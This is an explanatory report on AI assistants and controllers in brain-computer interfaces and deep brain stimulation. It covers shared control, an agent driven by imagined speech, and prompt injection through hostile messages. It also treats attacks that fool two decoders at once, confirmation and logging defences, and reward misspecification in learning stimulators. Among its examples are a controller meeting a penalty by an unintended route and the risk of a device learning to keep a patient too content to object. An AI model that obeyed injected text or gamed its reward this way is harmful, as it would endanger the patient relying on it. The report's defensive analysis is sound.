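Here w is the assistant's share of control. Suppose the user pushes left at full strength, which is 1, and the assistant, which has guessed wrong, pushes right with the same strength. The cursor moves left at 0.4 if w is 0.3, but right at 0.4 if w is 0.7. The designer can let the user overrule a wrong guess by keeping w below one half in this example, or by making the assistant give up control when the user resists.

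Lee, Kao and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles, tested two assistants of this kind in *Brain–computer interface control with artificial intelligence copilots* (2025). They used EEG, which doesn't require surgery. With help, a participant with paralysis hit targets with a cursor at 3.9 times the unaided rate. The participant could also move blocks with a robotic arm, which was impossible without assistance.

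These are large gains, but only one participant had paralysis, and a higher hit rate does not measure how much of the control was the user's. Anyone assessing such an assistant should also ask for trials that set the assistant to aim at the wrong target and measure how often the user can overrule it and how long that takes.

### Carrying out a whole task

In October 2026 Neuralink demonstrated an agent that takes over after a single request. *В нейроинтерфейс Neuralink встроили чат-бот Grok* (Гоменюк, 2026) describes it as one of several prototypes from a three-day hackathon. The user imagines saying "Hey Neuralink" followed by a task, and Grok, an AI model from another of Elon Musk's companies, carries it out on the computer. The user in the demonstration was Kenneth, who has had ALS for seven years. Grok took over the screen and opened YouTube, according to 凤凰网's *马斯克脑机接口最狠升级！Grok接入大脑，意念可操控AI了*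 (2026).

According to 凤凰网, delegating a task to an agent appeals to engineers because the task can otherwise take dozens or hundreds of small cursor commands, all of which the user has to watch, whereas an agent needs only one sentence. But a user who watches every step can catch a mistake early. If errors are independent, an agent that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete ten steps without an error only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). At 99% per step, the figure is about 90%.

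Neuralink's decoder turns imagined speech into a request, and Grok works from that request. This is a less direct connection than the headline's claim in Euronews' *Elon Musk'ın beyin çipi firması Neuralink insan beynini Grok'a bağladı* (2026) that Neuralink has connected the human brain to Grok. Unless the device also passes on the decoder's confidence, Grok will treat a doubtful reading like a clear one.

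Another change from the same hackathon may matter as much for safety. Users previously had to press a button to start and stop the transcription of their speech. The system now detects from brain activity when the user wants to speak and switches the decoder on and off automatically. This is an improvement for someone who can barely move, but pressing the button was also a deliberate act that separated thinking about a request from making it. An ordinary speech decoder that starts by mistake produces stray words, but one connected to an agent could start a task.

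Neuralink announced the successful test on X, and the news reports do not say how many attempts failed. The participant is in the company's VOICE trial, which FDAAA TrialsTracker's *NCT07224256* lists as an early feasibility study due to finish in October 2028. The test is evidence that one person could start a task this way, but nobody has yet published an error rate for the agent.

### Whose words and whose choice

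When a language model produces fluent output, it is hard to tell whether the words are the user's or the model's. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Embracing Trustworthy Brain-Agent Collaboration as Paradigm Extension for Intelligent Assistive Technologies*, argue in favour of agents but take this objection seriously. A language model that works from noisy brain signals can make plausible errors, so users have to keep checking its output. Correcting one error may take several rounds of questions over a slow connection. Supervising the model this way is tiring and defeats much of the purpose of using an agent.

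Chen and colleagues reply that an agent can show how confident it is, ask when a request is ambiguous, and learn from the user's corrections. These measures are sensible, but showing confidence needs care. In the example of "old" and "cold", the combined system would assign 67% confidence to "cold" (0.012 out of 0.018), even though the brain signal favoured "old". A single confidence figure would hide this disagreement. The device should therefore show separately how well the brain signal alone supports each word, at least when the language model has changed which word is chosen.

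Asking the user to confirm a command is unreliable if the answer goes through the same decoder, because a decoder that has misread a request may also misread "no". A person with advanced ALS, unable to interrupt by speaking, might have to watch a device agree to a medical procedure in a clear voice, with no quick way to object. Doctors and relatives are unlikely to suspect an error, because the sentence makes sense.

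The model can also limit the user's options before the user selects one. Chen and colleagues describe a speller in which a language model adapts the flickering options on the screen and the layout of the task. If the model leaves out the option the user wants, the user will pick something else even if the decoder works perfectly. A speller like this needs a permanent "none of these" option and a way to spell freely.

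The main reply to these worries is that users gain speed and independence. *Superintelligence Superintimate* (2026) points out that people with locked-in syndrome or advanced ALS can often communicate only a few words a minute with eye tracking, letter boards or small facial movements. Harrell returned to full-time work with his implant, and Kenneth used his to phone his wife for the first time in seven years. Someone in their position might reasonably prefer fast speech with some errors to slow speech with almost none.

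Harrell's thousands of hours of use are stronger evidence for this than any demonstration, since people rarely keep using a device for five hours a day if it does not help them. They reveal less about hidden errors, because Harrell can notice a wrong word in a conversation, but the user of an agent may never find out that it opened the wrong file. The right amount of help also depends on the occasion. A user might want plenty of prediction when chatting with friends and a literal, word-by-word mode with a doctor or lawyer, and should be able to switch between them without assistance.

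Eye tracking and letter boards remain useful even for someone with a fast BCI. They are too slow for conversation, but they can convey a single "yes" or "no" quickly and without relying on the brain decoder.

### Misleading the agent with text

To answer a message or book a train ticket, an agent has to read text that other people wrote. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in that text, hoping the agent will obey them. For example, a user might imagine saying "read me my new messages", and one of the messages might tell the agent to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. This attack can work even when the user's brain activity is normal and the decoder gets every word right. The attacker needs no access to the implant and may only need the user's email address.

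Tai (2026), in *Brain-Prompt Injection*, proves a simple but important result about this attack. If an attacker changes only the text, a monitor that looks only at the brain signal will raise an alarm exactly as often as it would have done otherwise:

P(alarm with hostile text) − P(alarm without it) = 0

The device has to track where each piece of text came from and refuse any action requested only by an untrusted source. A better decoder or a more sensitive check for altered brain signals cannot help, because the attack leaves no trace in the brain signal.

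Tai tested this rule offline, using public EEG recordings of 60 people who moved or imagined moving their left or right fist. The decoded commands controlled harmless stand-ins for real actions, such as moving a cursor left or right. Provenance checks reduced the success rate of attacks using hostile text from 100% to zero.

Those figures follow from the rules Tai wrote for the test, so they confirm the test's logic but do not measure how often a real agent would obey a stranger. A trial with a real language model, Claude Opus 4.7, produced the same pattern, but its prompt also contained a fixed policy. For evidence that agents are vulnerable in practice, Tai cites the InjecAgent benchmark, which showed that 30 agents could follow malicious instructions hidden in the output of their tools.

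Provenance is also harder to use in daily life than in the test, where the researcher had labelled every text as trusted or untrusted. If a user asks an agent to pay the electricity bill in their inbox, the amount and account number have to come from an email that somebody else wrote. The agent can't pay the bill without these details, but a forged bill could redirect the money. The device can still use the details while treating them as untrusted, by showing them to the user before it pays.

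### When two decoders agree

Another tempting safeguard is to run two different decoders and act only when they agree. This catches many ordinary mistakes. It does not prove what the user intended, because both decoders read the same recording, and an attacker who can alter that recording may find one change that misleads both. Tai breaks the risk into three parts:

P(wrong action) = P(first decoder errs) × P(second errs when the first does) × P(device acts without asking)

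Suppose each of two decoders, tested alone, picks the attacker's command on 30% of altered recordings. If their errors are independent, both will pick it 9% of the time. If the same recordings mislead both, they will both pick it 30% of the time, and the second decoder adds no protection. To show which case applies, a manufacturer needs to test both decoders on the same altered recordings, because it can't be determined from how well each decoder resists attack alone or how often the two agree on normal signals.

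In Tai's own test, the attacker knew both decoders completely and could alter the data before they read it. Tai selected 800 cases from the ordinary recordings that both decoders had classified correctly. After the attack, both chose the wrong command in all 800. Decoders with extra training against such attacks did better, but they let 59% to 69% of the wrong commands through and rejected more than half of the genuine commands that a single decoder would have accepted.

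This experiment tested a worst case in software. When Tai shifted the alteration slightly in time, the two decoders agreed on the attacker's command only about 18% to 24% of the time, so an attacker working through real electrodes would need very precise timing. The experiment is still a counterexample to the claim that agreement between decoders proves the user's intent.

### What a separate confirmation costs

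The device can instead require a second signal before it acts. Tai simulated this with another EEG recording, which a separate decoder had to recognise as the same command with a score above a threshold. The designer sets the threshold by scoring recordings in which the user wanted something else. With 99 such recordings and a target of wrongly accepting at most 5%, the threshold is the 95th-lowest score. A new recording of the same kind is equally likely to fall into any of the 100 places in the ranking, and only five of them are above the threshold.

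This limit holds no matter how much an attacker distorts the original command, because the confirming decoder does not receive that command. It fails if the attacker can also alter the confirmation. At the 5% target, the device accepted about 5% of attacked commands when the attacker could not alter the confirmation and 99.8% when the attacker could. Confirming with a second thought, picked up by the same headset and sent over the same radio link, is therefore a weak safeguard against an attacker, although it may still catch honest mistakes. A separate switch, an eye tracker or a small facial movement would be better, provided the signal does not pass through the computer that the attacker controls.

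The threshold also has to be set with recordings that were not used to train the confirming decoder. An earlier run of the experiment set it with training recordings. In that run, 17.8% of attacked commands got through at the 5% target according to the paper's results table, though another passage gives 9.1%.

Even a confirmation that the attacker cannot touch has a price. Tai reports two rates. The false-accept rate is the share of attacked commands that the device carries out, and the usable share is the proportion of genuine commands whose confirmation it accepts. They have different denominators, so they do not add up to anything. For the main confirming decoder, they work out as follows:

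| Target for false accepts | Genuine commands accepted, out of 100 | Genuine commands refused, out of 100 | Attacked commands carried out, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 6 | 94 | 0 |
| 1% | 15 | 85 | 0.4 |
| 5% | about 34 | about 66 | about 5 |
| 10% | about 45 | about 55 | about 12 |

The abstract gives a more favourable result than the detailed results do. It pairs a false-accept rate of 0.000 with a usable share of 0.150, but in the detailed results the usable share at that false-accept rate is 0.060, and a usable share of 0.150 comes with a false-accept rate of 0.004. The other pair in the abstract, 0.119 with 0.452, agrees with the detailed results. The zero rate reflects no false accepts in 800 attacked cases, so the true rate could be as high as about 0.5%.

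A device that asked for confirmation every time would work poorly at either end of the table. At the strictest setting, the user would have to repeat almost everything. At the loosest, more than half of genuine commands would still fail on the first try, and about one in eight attacked commands would succeed. A second type of decoder accepted more genuine commands at every setting, but at most 47 out of 100.

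Retries make the device easier to use but weaken the protection. If the device allowed three attempts at the loosest setting and the attempts were independent, about 84 of 100 genuine commands would get through, and so would about 32 of 100 attacked ones. Real attempts would not be fully independent, but a manufacturer should still report both rates for the number of attempts it allows.

These figures do not measure whether a person would notice a wrong request and refuse it, because no one in the experiment was asked to approve anything. The "confirmation" was another recording from the same day. Tai also reports a version in which confirmation stopped every attack, but that version used the correct answer, which a real device does not have. A clinic would need to repeat the test with actual users and on different days, since drift could change the scores the threshold depends on.

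### What the log must contain

When an agent does something its user did not want, an investigator needs to know whether the decoder, the agent or an outsider was responsible. For example, a user may ask for new messages, and the agent may send an email even though the decoder read the request correctly. If the log omits the source of the instruction to send the email, nobody can tell afterwards whether that instruction came from a trusted app or a stranger's message.

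Tai proves that the same problem arises for each of several missing entries. For every action, the log needs:

- the command that each decoder produced;
- the source of any other text the agent used;
- the rule that was in force, such as "act if both decoders agree";
- the action the agent chose and whether the device carried it out;
- whether the user confirmed it, with the score and the threshold.

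In a security test, testers must also record in the log how both decoders responded to the altered signal. This cannot be done in daily use, because nobody knows that a signal has been altered. Reviewers can therefore use a complete daily log to identify an agent that obeyed hostile text, but the log alone is not enough to detect an attack that misled both decoders.

Such a log also records the user's life in detail, so it should stay under the user's control. Most entries do not need the raw brain recording. The agent must not be able to edit the log, because a misled agent could otherwise erase the evidence.

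### Matching the check to the stakes

If confirmation fails this often, a device should ask for it only when a mistake would be serious. Tai's test sorted actions by this risk. Checking the status or opening a menu could go ahead at once, a message stayed a draft, and preparing a money transfer or an alert needed confirmation even when the request came from a trusted source. The table extends this sorting to other actions a BCI user might take.

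| Action | Check beforehand | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Open a menu, scroll, read a message aloud | None | Go back one step |
| Write a message or edit a document | Keep it as a draft | Restore the earlier version |
| Send a message, delete a file | Simple confirmation, then a short delay | Cancel during the delay, or recover the file |
| Pay money, unlock a door, sign a consent form | Confirmation through a separate channel | Often impossible, so add a waiting period where the task allows |
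| Move a wheelchair or robotic arm | None for each movement, but fixed limits on speed and force | Stop at once; the user cannot take back a collision |

The confirmation has to show what the command will do, such as the amount and recipient of a payment. The device should take these details directly from the command it is about to carry out. If it displays the agent's summary instead, an agent misled by hostile text could describe a payment to a stranger as the electricity bill, and the user would approve it in good faith.

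Speech does not fit the table well. Users cannot hold a conversation while confirming each sentence, and they cannot take back a remark once a listener has heard it. The best remedy may be a single, easily decoded command that makes the device say "that was not what I meant", followed by a slower, more literal mode for the correction.

Tai's rule seems wrong for emergency calls. In the test, an alert counted as a serious action that required confirmation, but a paralysed person who cannot breathe properly should not have to get past a check that refuses more than half of genuine requests. A false alarm takes a few minutes of a carer's time, so the device should send the alert immediately and let the user cancel it afterwards.

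## Setting the goal and the limits of an AI that controls stimulation

Nobody can check every adjustment that a brain stimulator makes in a day, so the designer and the clinician have to decide beforehand what the controller should aim for and what limits it must stay within. A bad choice can harm the patient even when every signal is genuine and nobody has sent a hostile command.

### Adaptive stimulation with fixed rules

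Adaptive DBS for Parkinson's disease mostly relies on the beta rhythm, brain activity that repeats roughly 13 to 30 times a second. The rhythm tends to be strong when a patient's medication has worn off and movement is slow and stiff, and weaker when medication or stimulation is working. The electrodes that deliver the pulses also record the rhythm, so the implant can compare its strength with a threshold and adjust the stimulation.

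On 24 February 2025, Medtronic announced that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved its adaptive system, BrainSense (Medtronic, 2025). The company had announced approval for the European Union and the United Kingdom six weeks earlier. The adaptive mode is a software feature, and Citeline's *Medtronic Widens Parkinson's aDBS Opportunity With Key US Approvals* reports that more than 40,000 people already had an implant in which it could be switched on wirelessly. Newronica, PINS Medical and other companies also have adaptive systems, but the largest trial in patients' homes used Medtronic's.

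Stanslaski, Summers and colleagues (2024), in *Sensing data and methodology from the Adaptive DBS Algorithm for Personalized Therapy*, explain how clinicians set up the device in that trial, ADAPT-PD. Several of the researchers work for Medtronic. The clinician first finds two strengths of stimulation for each patient. The upper limit is the highest strength that controls symptoms off medication while keeping side effects to a minimum. The lower limit is the weakest strength that still controls symptoms on medication. Whatever the rhythm does, the controller has to obey one rule:

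lower limit ≤ stimulation ≤ upper limit

In the single-threshold mode, stimulation rises to the upper limit within a quarter of a second when the rhythm exceeds the threshold, and drops just as fast when the rhythm falls below it. A change on one side of the brain adjusts the stimulation on both sides. The slower dual-threshold mode raises stimulation over minutes when the rhythm is above the higher threshold, lowers it when the rhythm is below the lower one, and otherwise leaves it unchanged.

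Earlier studies let stimulation fall to zero, and in at least one of them some patients' symptoms occasionally returned. ADAPT-PD therefore set the lower limit at a strength that still gave acceptable relief. Participants could also pause the adaptive mode at any time and go back to their previous continuous settings. The device does not learn, so its thresholds and limits stay the same until a clinician changes them, and the clinician can always work out why stimulation went up.

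### What the trial found

ADAPT-PD enrolled 68 people already stable on continuous DBS. Koeglsperger, Scherer and colleagues (2026) report in their critical review, *Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation for Parkinson's Disease*, that the analysis left out about a third of them because their brain signal was inadequate or they could not tolerate adaptive stimulation. The main measure was "on" time, the daily hours when treatment controls the symptoms without causing troublesome involuntary movements. A participant counted as a success if on time fell by no more than one standard deviation compared with continuous stimulation. The dual-threshold mode succeeded for 91% of participants and the single-threshold mode for 79%.

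The test checks whether adaptive stimulation is much worse than continuous stimulation, not whether it is better. Average on time rose by about 1.4 hours a day, especially in the dual-threshold mode, but people differed widely. On time rose for 22 people and fell for 13 in the dual-threshold mode, and rose for 13 and fell for 16 in the single-threshold mode. Energy use fell by 11% to 13%, far less than the roughly 55% that small, short studies had suggested. Quality-of-life scores did not change.

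Participants knew when they were switching from continuous to adaptive stimulation, so their expectations may have influenced their diaries. The investigators also revised the main measure after the trial was designed. Nearly everyone who entered the long-term phase stayed on adaptive stimulation, but anyone who preferred continuous stimulation had already left the study. The evidence supports the modest conclusion Koeglsperger and colleagues draw, that adaptive DBS is feasible for people with a strong, stable beta signal and that continuous DBS should remain the default for everyone else.

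In a smaller study, *Chronic adaptive deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease*, Busch, Kaplan and colleagues (2025) programmed the dual-threshold mode for eight patients, who knew which mode they were using. Overall well-being improved on average, and six of the eight kept the adaptive mode. But the team also had to correct cases in which electrical artifacts made the device adapt wrongly during ordinary use. A heartbeat or a body movement can contaminate the beta reading, and Koeglsperger and colleagues consider the built-in protections too basic to deal reliably with movement. The clinician's limits restrict how far a false reading can change the stimulation.

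Even a clean recording of beta activity gives little information about some symptoms. Koeglsperger and colleagues report that beta activity explains only about 17% to 20% of the variation between patients in the severity of their movement symptoms. It does not track tremor, and its relationship with mood is weak and inconsistent. Beta may track changes within one patient better than differences between patients, and an adaptive device only needs to track changes within its user. Still, a controller that measures only beta cannot detect that its user has become depressed.

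### Controllers that learn

Researchers hope that machine learning can use more of the signal and suit each patient better than a pair of thresholds. *Artificial intelligence in deep brain stimulation for movement disorders* (Souei, Ur Rehman and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 239 studies from 2000 to 2025 and found that none had reached routine clinical deployment. BrainSense has been approved, but it follows thresholds that a clinician sets rather than using machine learning.

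Of the 239 studies, 73 concerned adaptive stimulation. Only two of those tested their model on patients from another institution, and only six tested it on data from a later time. Both tests matter for a device that a person may keep for life. In one case Souei and colleagues describe, the accuracy of a model that recognised sleep from deep brain signals fell from 92% to 76% across nights. Souei and colleagues attribute the slow progress more to weak testing than to weak algorithms.

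The most ambitious of these controllers use reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. At each step it observes a state, such as the last few beta readings. It chooses an action, such as raising the stimulation, and receives a reward, a number that says how good the result was. Over many trials it develops a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that makes the total reward as large as possible. Designers usually count later rewards for less:

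total = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the first reward, r₂ the second, and so on, while γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. Ravivarapu, Bagwe and colleagues (2025), in *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning Controller for Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease*, used a γ of 0.99 and steps of two thousandths of a second. A reward one second (500 steps) away then counts for less than 1% of an immediate one (0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.007). Effects on the patient's speech in an hour or mood next week therefore have practically no influence on what the controller learns to do.

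### Where the training happens

Most of these controllers have learned only in simulation, where mistakes can't harm patients. Ravivarapu and colleagues trained theirs on a computer model of the brain circuits involved in Parkinson's disease for 150 episodes of 60 milliseconds each, or nine seconds of simulated brain activity. The controller suppressed the beta rhythm more strongly than a standard learning method did. Ravivarapu and colleagues say the reward discourages unnecessary stimulation, but its formula includes only beta, with no term for energy, side effects or the number of pulses.

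*In-Vivo Training for Deep Brain Stimulation* (Carter, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) included stimulation in the reward. The simulated controller used 31% less power than conventional DBS and reduced a disease-related signal slightly more. The signal measured 3,140 in the diseased model and 2,200 in the healthy one. The controller lowered it to 1,260, and conventional DBS lowered it to 1,360. Since conventional DBS also took the signal below the healthy level, the overshoot doesn't prove harm. But the controller's reward kept increasing as the signal fell, even below the healthy level.

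The same study shows how a penalty can fail to achieve its purpose. Carter and colleagues penalised high pulse rates because these can weaken the voice and cause nausea, but the controller settled on an average rate slightly above that of conventional DBS and saved power by making the pulses weaker. The researchers suggest that such a controller could keep learning inside a patient with no further tuning by a neurologist, but this would remove the person most likely to notice that the penalty had failed.

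Nguyen, Josephson and colleagues (2026), in *Neuromorphic Energy-Aware Learning for Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation*, trained a low-power neural network on a simulated rat brain circuit. In ten simulated runs, it reduced the disease-related rhythm by 45.2%. The paper's other main result, 80% less electrical charge than continuous deep brain stimulation (DBS), comes from a single run of a different experiment. Two other kinds of network, trained with the same reward, failed. One almost stopped stimulating and left the rhythm unchanged. The other stayed at maximum stimulation whether the simulated brain was healthy or not, and used 50.6% more energy than continuous DBS. Choosing a sensible reward is therefore not enough, because the model may not learn to maximize it.

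Stored recordings from patients are more realistic than a simulation, but they show only what happened under the settings in use at the time. *Deep Learning Model Predictive Control for Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease* (Steffen and Cannon, 2025) used recordings from four patients, made with the stimulation off, to test a controller that forecasts the rhythm and plans ahead instead of learning by trial and error. The controller beat two simpler methods by at least 20% in both suppressing the rhythm and limiting stimulation. But the researchers had to simulate how each brain would respond to the pulses, so the test provides little evidence of how the patients would have responded.

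Learning in the patient avoids this gap but requires trying settings on a person. In *Bandit Algorithms for Deep Brain Stimulation*, Gupta, Carter and colleagues (2026) propose a simpler learner that needs no prior training. In simulation, it typically settles on a setting in under two minutes. In a real patient, some of the settings tried during that time would be bad. Gupta, Carter and colleagues mention an experiment with reinforcement learning in patients but say that no commercial device uses it yet.

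### A learning controller tested on people

A study of stimulation from outside the skull shows what learning in a person involves. Humaidan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *A first realization of reinforcement learning-based closed-loop EEG-TMS*, used transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS), in which a coil held against the head activates the brain with magnetic pulses. The 25 participants were healthy. The algorithm read a brain rhythm through EEG and chose which of eight points in the rhythm's cycle the next pulses should hit. The pulses made a hand muscle twitch, and the size of the twitch determined the reward. When the aim was to increase the twitches, the reward was:

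reward = current average twitch − 1.5 × average twitch before training

In other sessions the researchers rewarded smaller twitches, or delivered the pulses at random points with no learning. They discarded sessions in which the rhythm was too weak, which left 29 that aimed for an increase, 22 that aimed for a decrease and 19 with random timing.

After 400 training trials, pulses at the learned point produced larger twitches than before in the "increase" sessions. In the "decrease" sessions, the twitches were smaller than in the "increase" sessions, but not reliably smaller than before training. Half an hour later, the twitches had grown in both groups, even though the algorithm had been rewarded for smaller ones in the "decrease" sessions.

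Humaidan and colleagues think the repeated pulses strengthened connections in the brain regardless of their timing. The reward was based only on the immediate response, so it could not reflect this strengthening. The abstract reports a long-term decrease in connectivity between brain areas after the "decrease" sessions, but the detailed results show no significant change. The researchers did not test whether participants moved differently afterwards.

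When people repeated a session with the same aim, the algorithm never chose the same point in the cycle twice. The best point may change from day to day, as the researchers believe, but an algorithm that learned imprecisely from 400 trials could produce the same pattern. An algorithm used for treatment would need to relearn often if the best point changes, but would need more data before anyone relied on its choice if the problem is imprecise learning.

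### A better score and a worse life

In AI research, alignment means getting a system to pursue what people actually want. For a stimulator, this is a practical problem of choosing what to measure. A simple reward might penalise the beta rhythm and energy use:

reward = −(0.7 × rhythm + 0.3 × energy)

Suppose one policy stimulates gently and steadily, while another gives strong bursts whenever the rhythm rises and very little in between. The table gives the rhythm as a percentage of its untreated level and energy as a percentage of what continuous stimulation uses. All the numbers are invented.

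| | Steady policy | Burst policy |
|---|---|---|
| Beta rhythm | 40 | 30 |
| Energy | 60 | 50 |
| **Reward** | **−46** | **−36** |
| Words a listener can understand | 90% | 70% |
| Patient's rating of own mood, out of 10 | 7 | 5 |

The burst policy scores higher (−36 versus −46) because it suppresses the rhythm more and uses less energy on average. But in this example its strong bursts spread to nearby tissue and affect speech and mood, and the reward doesn't include those effects. More training would only make the controller better at finding policies like this one.

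One possible fix is to stop rewarding the controller for lowering the rhythm once it is low enough, as the designs by Nguyen and by Steffen and Cannon do. If 40 or below is low enough, the burst policy gains nothing from reaching 30. But it still scores better on energy, −15 against −18.

The designer could also subtract points for lost speech. With a penalty of 1 point for each percentage point of words lost, the steady policy scores −56 and the burst policy −66. With a penalty of only 0.4 points, the scores are −50 and −48, so the burst policy wins again. The two are equal at 0.5. Setting the penalty means deciding how much speech a patient should give up for smoother movement, and a teacher might choose differently from a carpenter. Measuring speech at home would also require a microphone that stays on all day, and the reward would still leave out mood.

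Real patients face similar trade-offs. *Proceedings of the 13th annual deep brain stimulation think tank*, from a 2025 expert meeting, describes a study of people with Parkinson's disease whose feet suddenly "freeze" while they walk. Stimulation at a low pulse rate improved their walking but not their slowness or tremor. A higher rate improved all the movement scores. A reward based only on preventing freezing would not have steered a controller toward the higher rate.

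Patients' stated preferences are also an incomplete guide. In ADAPT-PD, about 45% of participants preferred adaptive stimulation even though it gave them less on time than continuous stimulation. They may have valued something the diaries missed, such as a steadier day, or knowing they were trying a new treatment may have influenced them. A designer who rewarded the AI only for increasing on time would overrule these patients, but rewarding it only for matching their preferences might reinforce a placebo effect.

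### When the signal stands for a mood

The problem is harder in psychiatry. A neurologist can compare the beta rhythm with something visible, such as how quickly a patient taps a finger. Depression has no comparable visible measure, so researchers have to link a brain signal to what patients say about their mood. The controller then works from an estimate of that mood.

The evidence for closed-loop treatment of depression is also much more limited. The entry on it in *Closed-loop neuromodulation* (Lu and Miao, 2026) is based on a single patient, whose implant responded to activity in the amygdala, a region involved in emotion. The patient had a rapid and lasting remission. This is encouraging, but it cannot show whether the same signal would work in anyone else.

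A controller that searches for the best estimate will tend to find errors in the estimate:

estimated mood = actual mood + error

Suppose a controller tries 20 settings that all leave the patient's mood the same, and each estimate of mood has a random error with a standard deviation of 5 points. The setting with the best estimate will appear, on average, about 9 points better than it is. A clinician can expose this error by testing that setting again, because the second estimate is unlikely to be so far off in the same direction.

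Retesting does not help if the stimulation changes the signal without changing the patient's mood. The pulses might suppress the amygdala activity that the device measures while the patient feels as bad as before, and its estimate of mood would improve every time. The patient's own reports are a check on the estimate, but stimulation can influence them by affecting mood and judgement. Outside evidence, such as a relative's observations or whether the patient has gone back to work, is therefore more important than it would be for a tremor.

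A controller also has more trouble learning which action helped when the outcome is slow to appear. Stiffness can respond to stimulation quickly, but mood may take days or weeks to change. By then the controller has made thousands of adjustments, and the patient may have changed medication or lost a job. Designers may be tempted to reward the fast brain signal because the controller can learn from it, even though the slow outcome is the one that matters.

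An AI that controls stimulation should not aim to minimize sadness. Someone whose parent has just died should be able to grieve, and a controller that treats grief as a symptom would work against its user's interests even if it estimated mood perfectly. The patient and clinician need to agree beforehand which states the device should leave alone.

### What the safeguards cost

Since no reward captures everything a patient cares about, a safe device also needs protections that do not depend on the reward. Each protection can reduce the device's benefit to the patient.

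| Safeguard | What it prevents | What the patient may lose |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed output limits outside the model | Stimulation beyond the approved range | Extra relief on an unusually bad day |
| Constrained learning | Settings that seem likely to cause side effects | Good settings that the model wrongly rules out |
| Testing on stored data | First trying a plainly bad policy on a person | Time, and any benefit from settings that the data do not cover |
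| Slow updates | Changes that nobody has checked | Accuracy when the disease or medication changes |
| Return to a known setting | A long spell of bad stimulation | The adaptive benefit after every false alarm |
| Off switch within reach | Harm that the patient notices and wants to stop | Symptom relief after a press by mistake |

Output limits are the most dependable because they work even if the model has learned something badly wrong. Steffen and Cannon rely on limits to how strong the stimulation can be and how fast it can change to keep their design safe, and they admit that their model cannot guarantee the brain's response. The limits should apply to the total charge as well as to each setting. A controller allowed to double the strength, length and rate of the pulses can deliver eight times the charge (2 × 2 × 2), even though each change may look modest on its own.

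A learning controller may also spend much of its time at a limit. In Nguyen's test with constant disease, the controller drove the pulse rate towards the maximum. The clinician should therefore choose an upper limit that the patient could tolerate all day, as in ADAPT-PD. A narrow range is safer, but it makes adaptive stimulation more like continuous stimulation, and if the range is too narrow, the controller can't adjust stimulation enough to be useful.

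In constrained learning, the controller is trained to find the highest reward among policies whose predicted harm stays below a set level. Souei and colleagues report that a method of this kind reduced adverse events from 12% to 5% when it searched for stimulation settings for dystonia, a disorder that causes involuntary muscle contractions. The wording of the limit also matters, because a rule that allows slurred speech for at most 1% of the day permits more than 14 minutes of it, which could all fall within one important phone call.

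Stored data can rule out some bad policies before anyone tries them, but they contain few examples of whatever the old controller avoided. If it used strong stimulation in 50 out of 1,000 decisions, a new policy that always uses strong stimulation can be judged on only those 50 outcomes. The old controller may also have used it only when symptoms were severe, so the outcomes may not apply when symptoms are mild. A favourable result on stored data supports beginning a cautious trial in the clinic, but does not replace that trial.

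Slow updates give a clinician time to compare the new policy with the old one, and they keep an approved product from changing every hour. They suit Parkinson's disease better than they suit the magnetic stimulation study, where the best timing appeared to change between sessions. The delay protects the patient only if the clinician reviews the new policy carefully, and Souei and colleagues warn that clinicians under time pressure may accept a model's recommendation at face value.

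ADAPT-PD gives a rough idea of how much a patient would lose by returning to a known setting. A day back on continuous stimulation would reduce on time by about 1.4 hours on average. But 13 people had more on time with continuous stimulation than in the dual-threshold mode, so the fallback would have been an improvement for them. Given these figures, a device can fall back readily when its signal disappears or its output stays at a limit for hours. The clinician should review the fallback setting from time to time, because a setting that suited the patient three years ago may no longer control the symptoms.

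Because of the risk of rebound symptoms, the off switch should usually return the patient to that setting too. People with Parkinson's disease may be at their stiffest when they need the switch, so it has to work with a clumsy hand. A patient whose mood the device has altered may also not want to press it. Someone the patient chose in advance could hold a second switch, though the patient would lose some independence.

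The designer also has to decide what the controller should learn when the patient presses the switch. If a press lowers the reward, the controller may learn to avoid causing discomfort, but it may also learn to keep the patient too content or too passive to object. It is safer to leave presses out of the reward and report them to the clinician, although the controller will then take longer to learn what the patient dislikes.

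## Finding out whether a device is changing how its user thinks

An off switch helps only if the patient wants to use it. Stimulation can affect mood and judgement, so a harmful setting may feel pleasant, and the patient may see no reason to complain or turn the device off.

### What stimulation can do to mood and judgement

Leentjens and colleagues described a much-discussed case in *Manipulation of mental competence* (2004). A 62-year-old Dutch man had begun DBS for advanced Parkinson's disease three years earlier. The stimulation made him manic, and a mood-stabilising drug did not help. He behaved chaotically, had grandiose ideas, ran up serious debts and was no longer competent to make decisions. When his doctors changed the settings, his mood returned to normal and he regained his insight, but his Parkinson's symptoms became much worse. Leentjens, Horstkötter and de Wert (2017) write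 that a compromise had become harder to find as the disease progressed.

While the patient was competent, his doctors asked him to choose between remaining bedridden without deep brain stimulation and keeping the stimulation but living in a psychiatric ward. He chose the stimulation, according to *Brainjacking in deep brain stimulation and autonomy* (Pugh, Pycroft and colleagues, 2018).

His electrodes were in the subthalamic nucleus, a small structure that surgeons often target in Parkinson's disease. Some parts of it are involved in emotion and lie very close to the parts involved in movement. *Theta Oscillations at Subthalamic Region Predicts Hypomania State After Deep Brain Stimulation* describes 22 patients whose mood rose when clinicians first tested their stimulation settings. The electrode contact that caused the euphoria was on average about 2 mm from the point where a slow brain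 rhythm was strongest, which might help clinicians avoid such contacts. But the researchers chose these patients because they had shown the effect, so the study can't be used to estimate how common it is.

Judgement can also change in less obvious ways. *Effects of deep brain stimulation of the subthalamic nucleus* (Jahanshahi, 2013) reviews evidence that stimulation can make it harder to hold back a habitual response when the situation calls for another. Someone could have this difficulty without feeling any different.

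Mosley and colleagues interviewed ten Australian patients and their spouses about psychiatric symptoms after DBS. The title of their study includes the phrase "Woe betides anybody who tries to turn me down", which suggests why a clinic can't rely on patients to ask for less stimulation. They selected the participants deliberately, so these interviews don't provide a rate either. The study is one of 36 in a review by Starke, Basaran Akmazoglu and colleagues (2024), *Qualitative studies involving users of clinical neurotechnology*.

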